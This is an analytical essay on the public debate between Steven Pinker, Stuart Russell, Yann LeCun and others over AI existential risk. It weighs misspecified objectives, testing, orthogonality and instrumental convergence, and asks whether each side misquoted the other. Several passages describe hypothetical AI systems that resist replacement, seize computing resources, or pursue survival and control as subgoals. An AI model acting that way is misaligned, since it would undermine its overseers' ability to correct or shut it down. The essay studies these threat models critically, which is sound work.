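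Pinker then asked whether AI researchers need to be warned against building an all-powerful machine to maximise human happiness. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed something similar in 2001. He suggested that machines could learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then build the results into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky invented the tiny smileys as an objection to this. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor version of the idea, since a machine that clever would not mistake a smiley for a person. Hibbard's proposal gives some reason for the warning, but one proposal from 2001 is weak evidence that engineers in general need it.

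### One goal or many

Russell called the distinction between one goal and several a red herring. That distinction makes Pinker's car, whose designers had several goals, look like a good answer to the paper-clip machine. But a machine with several goals must sometimes choose between them, and if its choices are consistent, they amount to a single ranking of possible futures. A car designer who accepts a slightly slower car in return for much better brakes is using such a ranking. For Russell, the question was whether the ranking leaves anything out.

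Russell said that even with a thousand terms in the objective, there would probably be a million more that nobody had thought of. People who list what humans value don't mention the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He then repeated the point that Muehlhauser had quoted to LeCun, that optimisers tend to push whatever is left out of the objective to extremes.

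This can happen to a machine with two goals. Suppose it has 10 units of water to share among a town's homes (x), farms (y) and river (z). The townspeople need all three, so the true value of a plan is x × y × z, which is zero if any of the three gets no water. The best plan gives each a third of the water and is worth about 37. But the designers forget the river and tell the machine to maximise x × y.

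| Water for homes, farms and river | Score on the machine's objective | True value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 3 | 12.25 | 36.75 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 25 | 0 |

The machine chooses the last plan because it scores highest, even though the plan is useless to the town. It balances two sensible goals perfectly, so it has the ability that Pinker says "is intelligence". It doesn't misunderstand anything or seek power. The example shows that having several goals does not make a machine safe.

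But the result depends on what people value. If farms and homes could fully replace the river, the true value would be x + y + z, every plan in the table would be worth 10, and forgetting the river would do no harm. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out general conditions for this kind of failure in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They also showed that people can do better if they can update the objective as they go along, which is close to what LeCun had proposed.

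Rough safeguards can also work well. If the designers require at least 3 units for the river, the machine gives it exactly 3, and the plan is worth 36.75, or about 99 per cent of the best possible. The designers don't need a perfect theory of what the town wants to set this minimum, as long as they remember to include the river.

So Russell goes too far in calling the number of goals a complete red herring. As he admitted in the same conversation, adding more to the objective can reduce the risk. A machine with a thousand well-chosen goals has fewer important things left to ignore than one with a single goal. Pinker was right that the scare stories all feature a single goal, and Russell did not give him one with twenty goals. The water example answers Pinker in principle, but we can't infer from it how often careful designers would leave out something as important as a river.

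### What testing can and cannot find

Pinker could reply that any competent engineer would test the water machine and notice the dry river. They surely would if it dried up during a trial, but suppose the machine is weak at first and can divert only a little water, so it ends up with the second plan in the table. The trial would look like a success, because the homes and farms do better and the town as a whole loses less than 1 per cent. The serious damage comes later, when a better version with the same objective controls more sluices.

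Russell made a similar point about ordinary testing. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug in its multiplication circuitry. The bug was actually in division. A table used by the chip was missing a few entries, which Intel estimated affected about one in nine billion random divisions. A mathematician noticed the wrong results in 1994, and Intel eventually offered replacements. Russell argued that an AI would be much harder to test than a chip because testers would have to check its effects on the world as well as its internal calculations.

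The Pentium also shows what Pinker means by a culture of safety: the tests missed the flaw, but somebody noticed it and the company fixed it. In his essay, he points out that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents in advanced societies have fallen by more than 95 per cent since the first half of the twentieth century, partly because engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. That is a good reason to expect people to correct many faults in AI. But it depends on people surviving the accidents and learning from them, and an AI, unlike the Pentium, might try to stop people from replacing it.

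Pinker also used Russell's point about complexity against him. If the world is too complicated for us to foresee everything a machine might do, he argued, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee everything we might do, so it won't outsmart us flawlessly. It would have to learn through experiments, which take time. This is a good objection to stories in which the machine never makes a mistake, and Russell agreed that some claims about superintelligence are physically impossible. But the tester's task is harder than the machine's, because ruling out disaster requires considering every dangerous plan, and the machine needs only one that works.

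Russell said that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because we would probably get early warnings and could then restrict further development or find a way to make it safe. Pinker said that his assessment mostly agreed with Russell's. They disagreed about whether discussing extreme failures helps. Russell compared such discussion to a nuclear engineer asking what would happen if molten sodium from the reactor met the water in the turbines. Pinker replied that ordinary engineering discussions are not about how the human species might end.

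Pinker also worried that work on AI risk takes talent that could go into climate change, pandemics or nuclear war. If any imaginable threat to humanity deserves attention, however improbable, he said, we ought to take precautions against "toxic killer gerbils". Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea. Pinker's objection is strong against anyone who relies on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, but Russell argued instead from his view that AI would obviously have global effects and that people already had a habit of giving it the wrong objectives.

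Testing is therefore still Pinker's best reply to the original argument, if he offers it as a reason to expect that people will find dangerous objectives in time. That reply would clearly count as "premise rejected" because it denies premise 4, but it wouldn't show that the argument refutes itself.

### Can a machine with one goal be intelligent?

Pinker told Russell that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be a menace but also "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. This complaint was a little unfair, because Pinker was talking about the ability to balance conflicting goals, which a competent villain could also have. But Pinker's remark has the same problem as his 2019 letter. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, having only one can't make a machine unintelligent.

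In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball strategy, he wrote, is intelligent if you are trying to win the game and stupid if you are trying to throw it. By this standard, a machine that makes paper clips ingeniously is intelligent, even if we find the paper clips pointless. However, he said that "a goal" was shorthand for several goals that trade off against each other.

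The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon distinguish two kinds of intelligence in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to whatever goals one has. General intelligence, the kind humans have, also includes the ability to consider whether those goals are worth pursuing. If Pinker means instrumental intelligence, he is right that goals are extraneous to it, but then a machine with one goal can be highly intelligent. If he means general intelligence, he may be right that such a machine lacks it, but then goals are not entirely extraneous to intelligence.

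Müller and Cannon were criticising the case for AI risk, not Pinker. They argued that its proponents make the same switch in the other direction, using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence when they say that machines will surpass us, but only instrumental intelligence when they say that a superintelligent machine could have any goal. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider its goal of making paper clips, while one with only instrumental intelligence might not be able to overpower us.

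Häggström replied in a paper the same year that the standard argument survives this criticism, and he seems to be right for two reasons. First, a machine could be general in the sense of being good at many different tasks, including the planning, persuasion and engineering it would need to overpower people, without being disposed to question its final goal. Second, even a machine that did examine its goal would have to judge it by some standard. If its only standard was the number of paper clips, it would presumably endorse the goal of making them. Someone who believes that reason can discover moral truths and motivate us to act on them will not accept this, but Pinker can't use that reply while also agreeing with Hume that reason doesn't supply goals.

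### What Pinker has said since 2020

Pinker still objected to single-goal scenarios in 2022. He complained to Aaronson about theorists who give an imaginary AI a "preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer and worry about the "hilarious collateral damage". He did not mention Russell's answer that several goals amount to one ranking. Most of what he wrote was about whether superintelligence makes sense, which bears on premise 5.

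As a test case, Aaronson imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. He said that, together with copies of other geniuses, it would soon be part of the leading intellectual force on Earth. Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to quantum physics or world affairs, and that making scientists think a thousand times faster would not speed up science a thousandfold, because experiments would still take just as long. That is a good reason to expect a smaller speed-up, but it doesn't show that people could easily stay in control of such AIs.

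In July, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, saying that anyone could define and would recognise them, but that they will almost certainly never exist. Aaronson saw this as a big change, because he had understood Pinker to mean that we could not even recognise superintelligence. If the only question was whether superintelligence is physically possible, Aaronson saw no reason to think that human brains were near the limit. The width of the birth canal had restricted their size, and they had not evolved to do algebraic number theory.

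Pinker also asked in 2022 why anyone would want a general system when they could have the best possible driver, translator or dishwasher-emptier. Companies turned out to want generality, and the same chatbot can now translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form. This doesn't make such systems dangerous, but it is evidence against his expectation that AI would consist of separate tools for separate jobs.

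In 2023 the writer Richard Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker about alignment. Hanania suggested that debates about IQ might have led people to place the intelligence of all animals and machines on one scale. Pinker had already warned Aaronson against this, saying that IQ measures differences among people and has no bearing on AI safety.

By September 2025, Pinker was more impressed by language models. He told Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler (*Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*, 2025) that they could do more than he would have guessed from how they are built. He said his intuitions might be useless for systems trained on data that a child would need 30,000 years to listen to. He still thought they probably worked quite differently from the human brain. Cowen did not ask him about existential risk.

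A year later the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 20 per cent, challenged Pinker to a public debate about it. Pinker declined and explained why in an open letter in the magazine Quillette. According to *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT Home of a report in The Decoder, he wrote that the paper-clip machine and similar doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. If that is what he wrote, it is less accurate than his account in 2019 and 2020, when he correctly classed the paper-clip scenario as accidental harm. But a summary of a summary may have merged two objections that Pinker kept separate.

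The same account says that he admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission matters more for his 2019 argument, since he had called the scenarios self-refuting partly because nobody would be foolish enough to hand power to an untested machine. Releasing a product recklessly is much less extreme than giving it control of the universe, but he can no longer assume that the companies will be cautious. He now lists unconstrained AI agents among the dangers he takes seriously, alongside bioterrorism and cyberattacks. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control, all of which Russell could support.

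In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander responded to Pinker's objection that the scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an omniscient machine. Alexander said his own argument required nothing so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. This argument doesn't require omniscience, so Pinker's objection doesn't apply to it. But Pinker could grant that machines will surpass us and still ask why their goals would be so badly wrong, and comparing GPT-6 with GPT-3 doesn't answer that.

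## Who held the dominance view, and whether the critics were misquoted in turn

In his 2020 conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker described a kind of scare story in which a machine "will inevitably want to dominate and exploit" us as soon as it becomes intelligent. Russell answered that he didn't know of "any serious thinkers in the X-risk [existential risk] community" who thought a will to dominance was the problem, and he called the idea another straw man.

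Pinker and Russell could both be partly right. Pinker named nobody, so his claim holds if anyone has told such a story. Russell was speaking only of serious thinkers in one research community, so a remark by a journalist or a film director would not refute him.

### Did anyone think intelligence brings a wish to rule?

Some members of the public did hold something close to the dominance view. In a 2015 Slashdot discussion, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an anonymous commenter could not see how any intelligent being "won't want to make its own decisions" and take its own place in the social order. The commenter told anyone who doubted what happens to those who get in the way to "just look at history". Another reader replied, much as LeCun and Pinker would have, that greed and ambition come from Darwinian evolution. The first commenter predicted a wish for independence, which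 isn't quite a wish to rule, but did assume that this motive comes with intelligence.

The nearest academic example I can offer of the view Pinker criticized comes from Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. He argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines would dominate it next. But Warwick may have meant only that machines would dominate whatever they wanted, and he wrote before there was much of an existential-risk community.

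Stephen Hawking seems a better candidate because he did reason from human history, but he was reasoning about aliens. The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, recalled Hawking's 2010 warning that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy us, since "we only have to look at ourselves" to see how intelligent life might turn out. Livio thought Hawking's fear of AI was similar. But human history is at least some guide to aliens because they would presumably have evolved, and it was Livio who connected the two warnings.

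Hawking did not attribute a motive to machines in his own warning about AI, which he gave to the BBC in December 2014. He said that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". A listener could take this to mean that machines would want to replace us, or that they would replace us without caring either way.

### What Hawking, Musk and Harris said when they explained themselves

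Hawking clarified his view in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the answers. A teacher complained that the media presented Hawking's view as a belief in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented it, and wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who might flood an anthill without hating ants.

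A biologist then put almost exactly LeCun and Pinker's objection to Hawking. Species compete because billions of years of selection made them competitive, the biologist wrote, so why expect this of an AI? Hawking accepted that we should not assume an AI will have the goals of an evolved creature. But he argued, citing Omohundro, that survival and resources would help an AI achieve whatever goal it had. His answers cover the independence of goals from intelligence, the usefulness of power, and the problem of a capable machine with a faulty goal. He called the tendency to seek survival and resources a "drive", the word Bostrom had objected to. When Pinker quoted Hawking in 2018, he used only the line about the end of the human race, though Hawking's explanation had been public for more than two years.

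Elon Musk is harder to classify because he said different things to different audiences. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", which suggests malice but doesn't explain how the harm would come about. But in Dowd's Vanity Fair article he described a self-improving strawberry picker that covers the world in strawberry fields, and in the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* he used Hawking's ant analogy, saying that road builders destroy an anthill with "no hard feelings". Both of these examples are about goals that leave people out.

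Sam Harris, a writer and podcast host, was more explicit. In a 2016 TED talk he said the worry was not that machines would become "spontaneously malevolent" but that a slight divergence between their goals and ours could destroy us, and he also used ants to illustrate the point.

Newspaper coverage of Hawking's answers was better than one might expect, except in the headlines. The Independent's headline said AI could wipe out humanity "when it gets too clever", which suggests that cleverness alone would be the cause. The article explained that machines might kill us by accident, and quoted Hawking's line about malice. Nerdist, an entertainment site, also reported that Hawking did not expect machines to learn malice.

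So Russell's statement holds up fairly well. Hawking, Musk and Harris were among the most prominent people warning about AI in these years, and none of the reasons they gave was that intelligence brings a wish to rule. A handful of quotations can't rule out a counterexample elsewhere, though Russell could dismiss some counterexamples as not "serious".

Pinker's 2014 comment looks more reasonable beside the talk it accompanied. Lanier summarised the "usual sequence of thoughts" as "the machines will become smart, they'll take over, they'll destroy us", but gave no reason why being smart would lead to taking over. He also described an influential group in the technology industry who thought computers would inevitably take over from people, and said some of them were looking forward to it. Pinker supplied a reason, alpha-male psychology, and then refuted it. This was a guess at why the people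 in Lanier's talk expected a takeover, though not a silly one. But MIRI took the discussion to be partly about Bostrom's book, where the reason was quite different.

### Gorillas, chimpanzees and aliens

People who worry about AI have often said things that make it easier to assume, as Pinker did, that they hold the dominance view. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that our fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. Russell called this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton told the New Yorker that less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

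These comparisons help explain why a superintelligent machine might have the power to get its way, which is premise 5 of the original argument, but not why it would want something bad for us. Russell covers that separately in his book as the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Somebody who has heard only about the gorillas has to guess the machine's motive, and the most familiar one is human ambition.

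The same gap appears in *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article in the Independent that Russell wrote with Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. It begins with the science fiction film *Transcendence*. The four imagined AI outsmarting financial markets, manipulating human leaders and developing weapons we cannot understand. They then asked whether we would do nothing if "a superior alien civilisation" announced it would arrive in a few decades.

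The article is incomplete by the test for summaries. It covers premise 5 at length but doesn't say what the machine would be trying to do, why power would help, or how its goal might go wrong. The comparison with aliens is a good argument for preparing early, since we would want to prepare whether or not the visitors were friendly. But readers who have seen films about alien invasions will probably assume the visitors are hostile. Hawking's anthill shows that a sentence or two could have fixed this.

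Russell used chimpanzees more carefully than this suggests. In IEEE Spectrum, he was answering Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who had argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, so on Kelly's reasoning we aren't smarter than they are. He added that this is little comfort to a species that survives "only because we deign to allow it". He made the same reply to Pinker in 2020, then compared a general facing an AI to the Iraqi army in the first Gulf War, which could not react as fast as the Americans made decisions.

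Pinker objected that both analogies assume that smarter systems "will therefore be in competition with us". He overlooked that Russell was using them to show that comparisons of intelligence make sense and that the difference matters. Still, Russell had picked one case in which the weaker side survives only if the stronger side allows it, and another in which the two sides were already at war. The example of a doctor who is better than her patient at diagnosing an illness would have made the same point without suggesting a fight.

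Pinker's analogies are also a little odd. He said that people who fear a will to power often reason that AI will do to us what we did to the dodos. But the sailors who landed on Mauritius weren't trying to dominate the dodos. They ate some, and the pigs, rats and monkeys that came with them probably did more damage by eating the eggs. The dodo is a much better example of accidental harm, the other kind of threat on Pinker's list. The conquistadors, whom he also mentions, fit his point better because many of them wanted titles and authority, although they also wanted gold, and conquest was a way to get it.

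Russell wrote the sentence most likely to mislead. After quoting LeCun's claim that AIs will not have destructive emotions unless we build them in, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that it doesn't matter whether we build in desires such as self-preservation or "in the extreme case, taking over the world". He said the machine "is going to have those emotions anyway", as subgoals of whatever objective we give it. Someone who stopped at the word "anyway" could cite Russell as a serious thinker who expects machines to have an urge to take over the world. The rest of the passage shows that he meant instrumental goals, but calling them emotions was careless in an article where he complained that people confuse the two.

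### Yudkowsky's warnings against human motives

Researchers worried about AI were warning against this confusion well before Pinker accused them of it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from ours. He opened a 2006 draft of a chapter on AI and global risk by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

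One of the misunderstandings he had in mind was anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to nonhuman things. In the published chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) explained it by evolution. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so we predict other minds by imagining ourselves in their place. Pinker's 2014 diagnosis was close to this, but Yudkowsky saw a reason to worry more, because people also assume without noticing that a machine will share their kindness or common sense.

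Yudkowsky also criticised arguments that go directly from what a machine could do to what it would do, which he called the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that it will, because nobody has shown that it would have a goal that requires them. One of his examples was the argument that a powerful enough AI could wipe out humanity, so we shouldn't build one. By this standard, which he published six years before the article in The Independent, the gorilla and alien analogies are bad arguments on their own.

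These warnings support Russell's claim about serious thinkers, since Yudkowsky was one of the founders of the field. They are weaker evidence that Pinker should have known better in 2014, because a chapter in an academic collection on global catastrophes reaches far fewer people than an article with Hawking's name on it. It's understandable that a psychologist would respond to the argument he kept hearing.

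### Had Pinker never heard of instrumental convergence?

On an AI forum, commenters discussing Pinker's 2022 debate with Aaronson were at least as quick to judge him as he had been to judge others. One admirer of his books was sad to see him arguing for years "without showing a familiarity with many of the core AI concepts". The commenter named instrumental convergence and corrigibility, which means that a machine does not resist when people correct it or switch it off.

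The commenter's claim misstates Pinker if it is meant to cover years of debate. He had described the survival argument to Russell two years earlier, and a person can know an argument and still answer it badly. The commenter has a better case on corrigibility, which Pinker seemed to think customers would insist on anyway.

Another commenter quoted Pinker's phrase about an "alpha-male lust for domination" and concluded that Pinker hadn't understood the other side's argument. The quotation is correct, but Pinker's next sentence on Aaronson's blog begins "Worst of all" and turns to the single-goal story, which he calls "the standard scenario". So he didn't think the lust for domination was his opponents' main argument. The commenter took the weakest point in Pinker's paragraph and treated it as his whole understanding of the subject. The verdict on the commenter is therefore "weak target", by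 the same test that LeCun and Zador's article failed.

Pinker had read about the orthogonality thesis, contrary to a suggestion in the same discussion that he might not have. He named it in 2020, and in the 2022 essay he wrote that a goal "is neither intelligent or unintelligent" and has to come from outside the system. One participant remembered his conversation with Russell, but mainly for Pinker's complaint that researchers project a will to power onto software. This left out Pinker's statement that accidental harm was "the more common" scenario.

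In fairness, the commenters were writing quick reactions, and they could not have learned from Pinker's 2022 text alone that he had ever considered power as a means to another goal.

The same thing happened in 2023 in the comments under Pinker's email discussion with Richard Hanania on Hanania's site. A commenter quoted Pinker as saying that only "a hypothetical clueless engineer" could think it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. The commenter recommended googling "instrumental convergence" and gave an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people ask a machine to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The proof might need an enormous amount of computing, so the machine would have reason to take over as many computers as it could.

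This is a good reply to Pinker because it doesn't depend on a clueless engineer. Nobody in Minsky's example gives the machine the goal of maximising its power. But the commenter called Pinker's sentence "clearly wrong", when it is true of the goals he was talking about, which are those that engineers build in. The objection should have been that his sentence doesn't address the usual reason for expecting a machine to seek power. Pinker also probably didn't need to look up the term.

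### Russell's summaries of Pinker and LeCun

When Russell complained that Pinker used "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish, he was responding to Pinker's opening statement, not to his later remark that a machine with one goal is "self-evidently unintelligent". Pinker had opened by saying that an AI that avoids idiocies such as flooding a town "is just AI", without any extra safeguards, and had added, "That's what intelligence consists of."

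Russell had some grounds for his interpretation, because flooding a town is idiotic only for a machine that cares about the town or has some other reason to keep it dry. If avoiding the flood is part of being intelligent, intelligence seems to include good behaviour. But in the same statement Pinker also repeated that goals are separate from intelligence. The verdict is "misstated", because Russell turned one inconsistent remark into a definition. He would have done better to point out the inconsistency.

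Russell's summary in IEEE Spectrum of Pinker's views on safety is less defensible. According to Russell, Pinker argued that it is inappropriate to call attention to the risks of AI because our culture of safety "will ensure that all serious risks from AI will be eliminated". Pinker thinks talk of extinction is harmful, so the first half of the summary is only somewhat exaggerated, but the word "all" makes him sound far more complacent than he was. His evidence for that culture was a steep fall in accidental deaths, not an end to them, and in 2020 he told Russell that no conceivable system has zero risk.

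Russell ended the same article by saying that the sceptics "have not even tried" to explain why superintelligent AI will never be developed. But he had just spent several paragraphs on Kelly's attempt to show that the idea makes no sense, and Pinker had made a similar attempt in *Enlightenment Now*. Russell may be right that these attempts fail, but the sceptics did try. He also complained that sceptics had not explained why such machines will "necessarily" remain under human control, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible only has to show that losing control is very unlikely.

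Near the end of the 2020 conversation, Russell retold his Facebook exchange with LeCun from memory. In his version, LeCun says there is no risk because you would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system. Russell mentions click-throughs, and LeCun says Facebook stopped using them years ago. When Russell asks why, LeCun answers, "Oh, because it was the incorrect objective."

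Russell's version differs from the preserved thread. It leaves out LeCun's conditions that the machine is superintelligent and has no safeguard terms, and it credits LeCun with Russell's own remark that Facebook had found out its objective was wrong. Russell deserves some latitude because he was speaking without notes about an exchange nine months old, but his version makes LeCun's claim much easier to refute with the example of Facebook.

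### Corrections and repetitions since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title omits the conditions that a fair summary of the argument must mention, but the book's online supplement is much more careful. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they reject arguments that rely on human motives, even when those arguments are "for our side". One example is the idea that AIs will resent having worked hard without pay and take revenge on us. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry that makes people vengeful.

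Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the story of a machine that carries on with its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people wanted something else. They call this mechanomorphism, the mistake of expecting an AI to behave like a runaway lawnmower. Like Bensinger, they expect a capable AI to know what its operators meant, and worry that it won't care. So they agree with Pinker that a brilliant machine wouldn't make elementary misunderstandings, but they don't think the danger depends on them.

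Yudkowsky and Soares's best illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had no passion for chess or desire to prove itself, and a human player without those motives would probably have given up the game. Deep Blue behaved as though it wanted to win because it searched through possible moves for ones that won, and some of its moves seemed inspired to Kasparov. The example clearly answers anyone who thinks a machine needs a competitive drive to compete, but it doesn't answer Pinker's objection to Russell's analogies, because IBM's engineers had built Deep Blue to play against an opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to explain why a machine built for some other purpose would end up opposed to us, and that explanation depends on their account of how training goes wrong.

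A month before the book came out, Hinton gave a short version of the argument at a conference in Las Vegas. CNN reported his prediction that smart AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doubted that people could keep such machines submissive, and proposed giving them something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby are the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Hinton was treating power as a means, as Russell does, but he looked to human psychology for the remedy, which makes it harder to persuade Pinker that the field doesn't think of machines as people.

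LeCun's reply on LinkedIn was fairer than much of what he had written in 2019. He didn't accuse Hinton of believing in an innate lust for power. He said Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan, in which engineers hardwire a machine's objectives and guardrails, including submission to humans and empathy. He compared these to the instincts that evolution gave animals. The two then disagreed mostly about whether the guardrails would hold, which is a dispute about premise 4.

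In September 2026 LeCun was still denying that intelligence leads to domination, although Hinton hadn't claimed that it does. Pinker's open letter, if the Chinese summary of it is right, also treated the paper-clip machine as a story about domination. Yudkowsky and Soares had explained a year earlier that they expected an AI to be indifferent to us.
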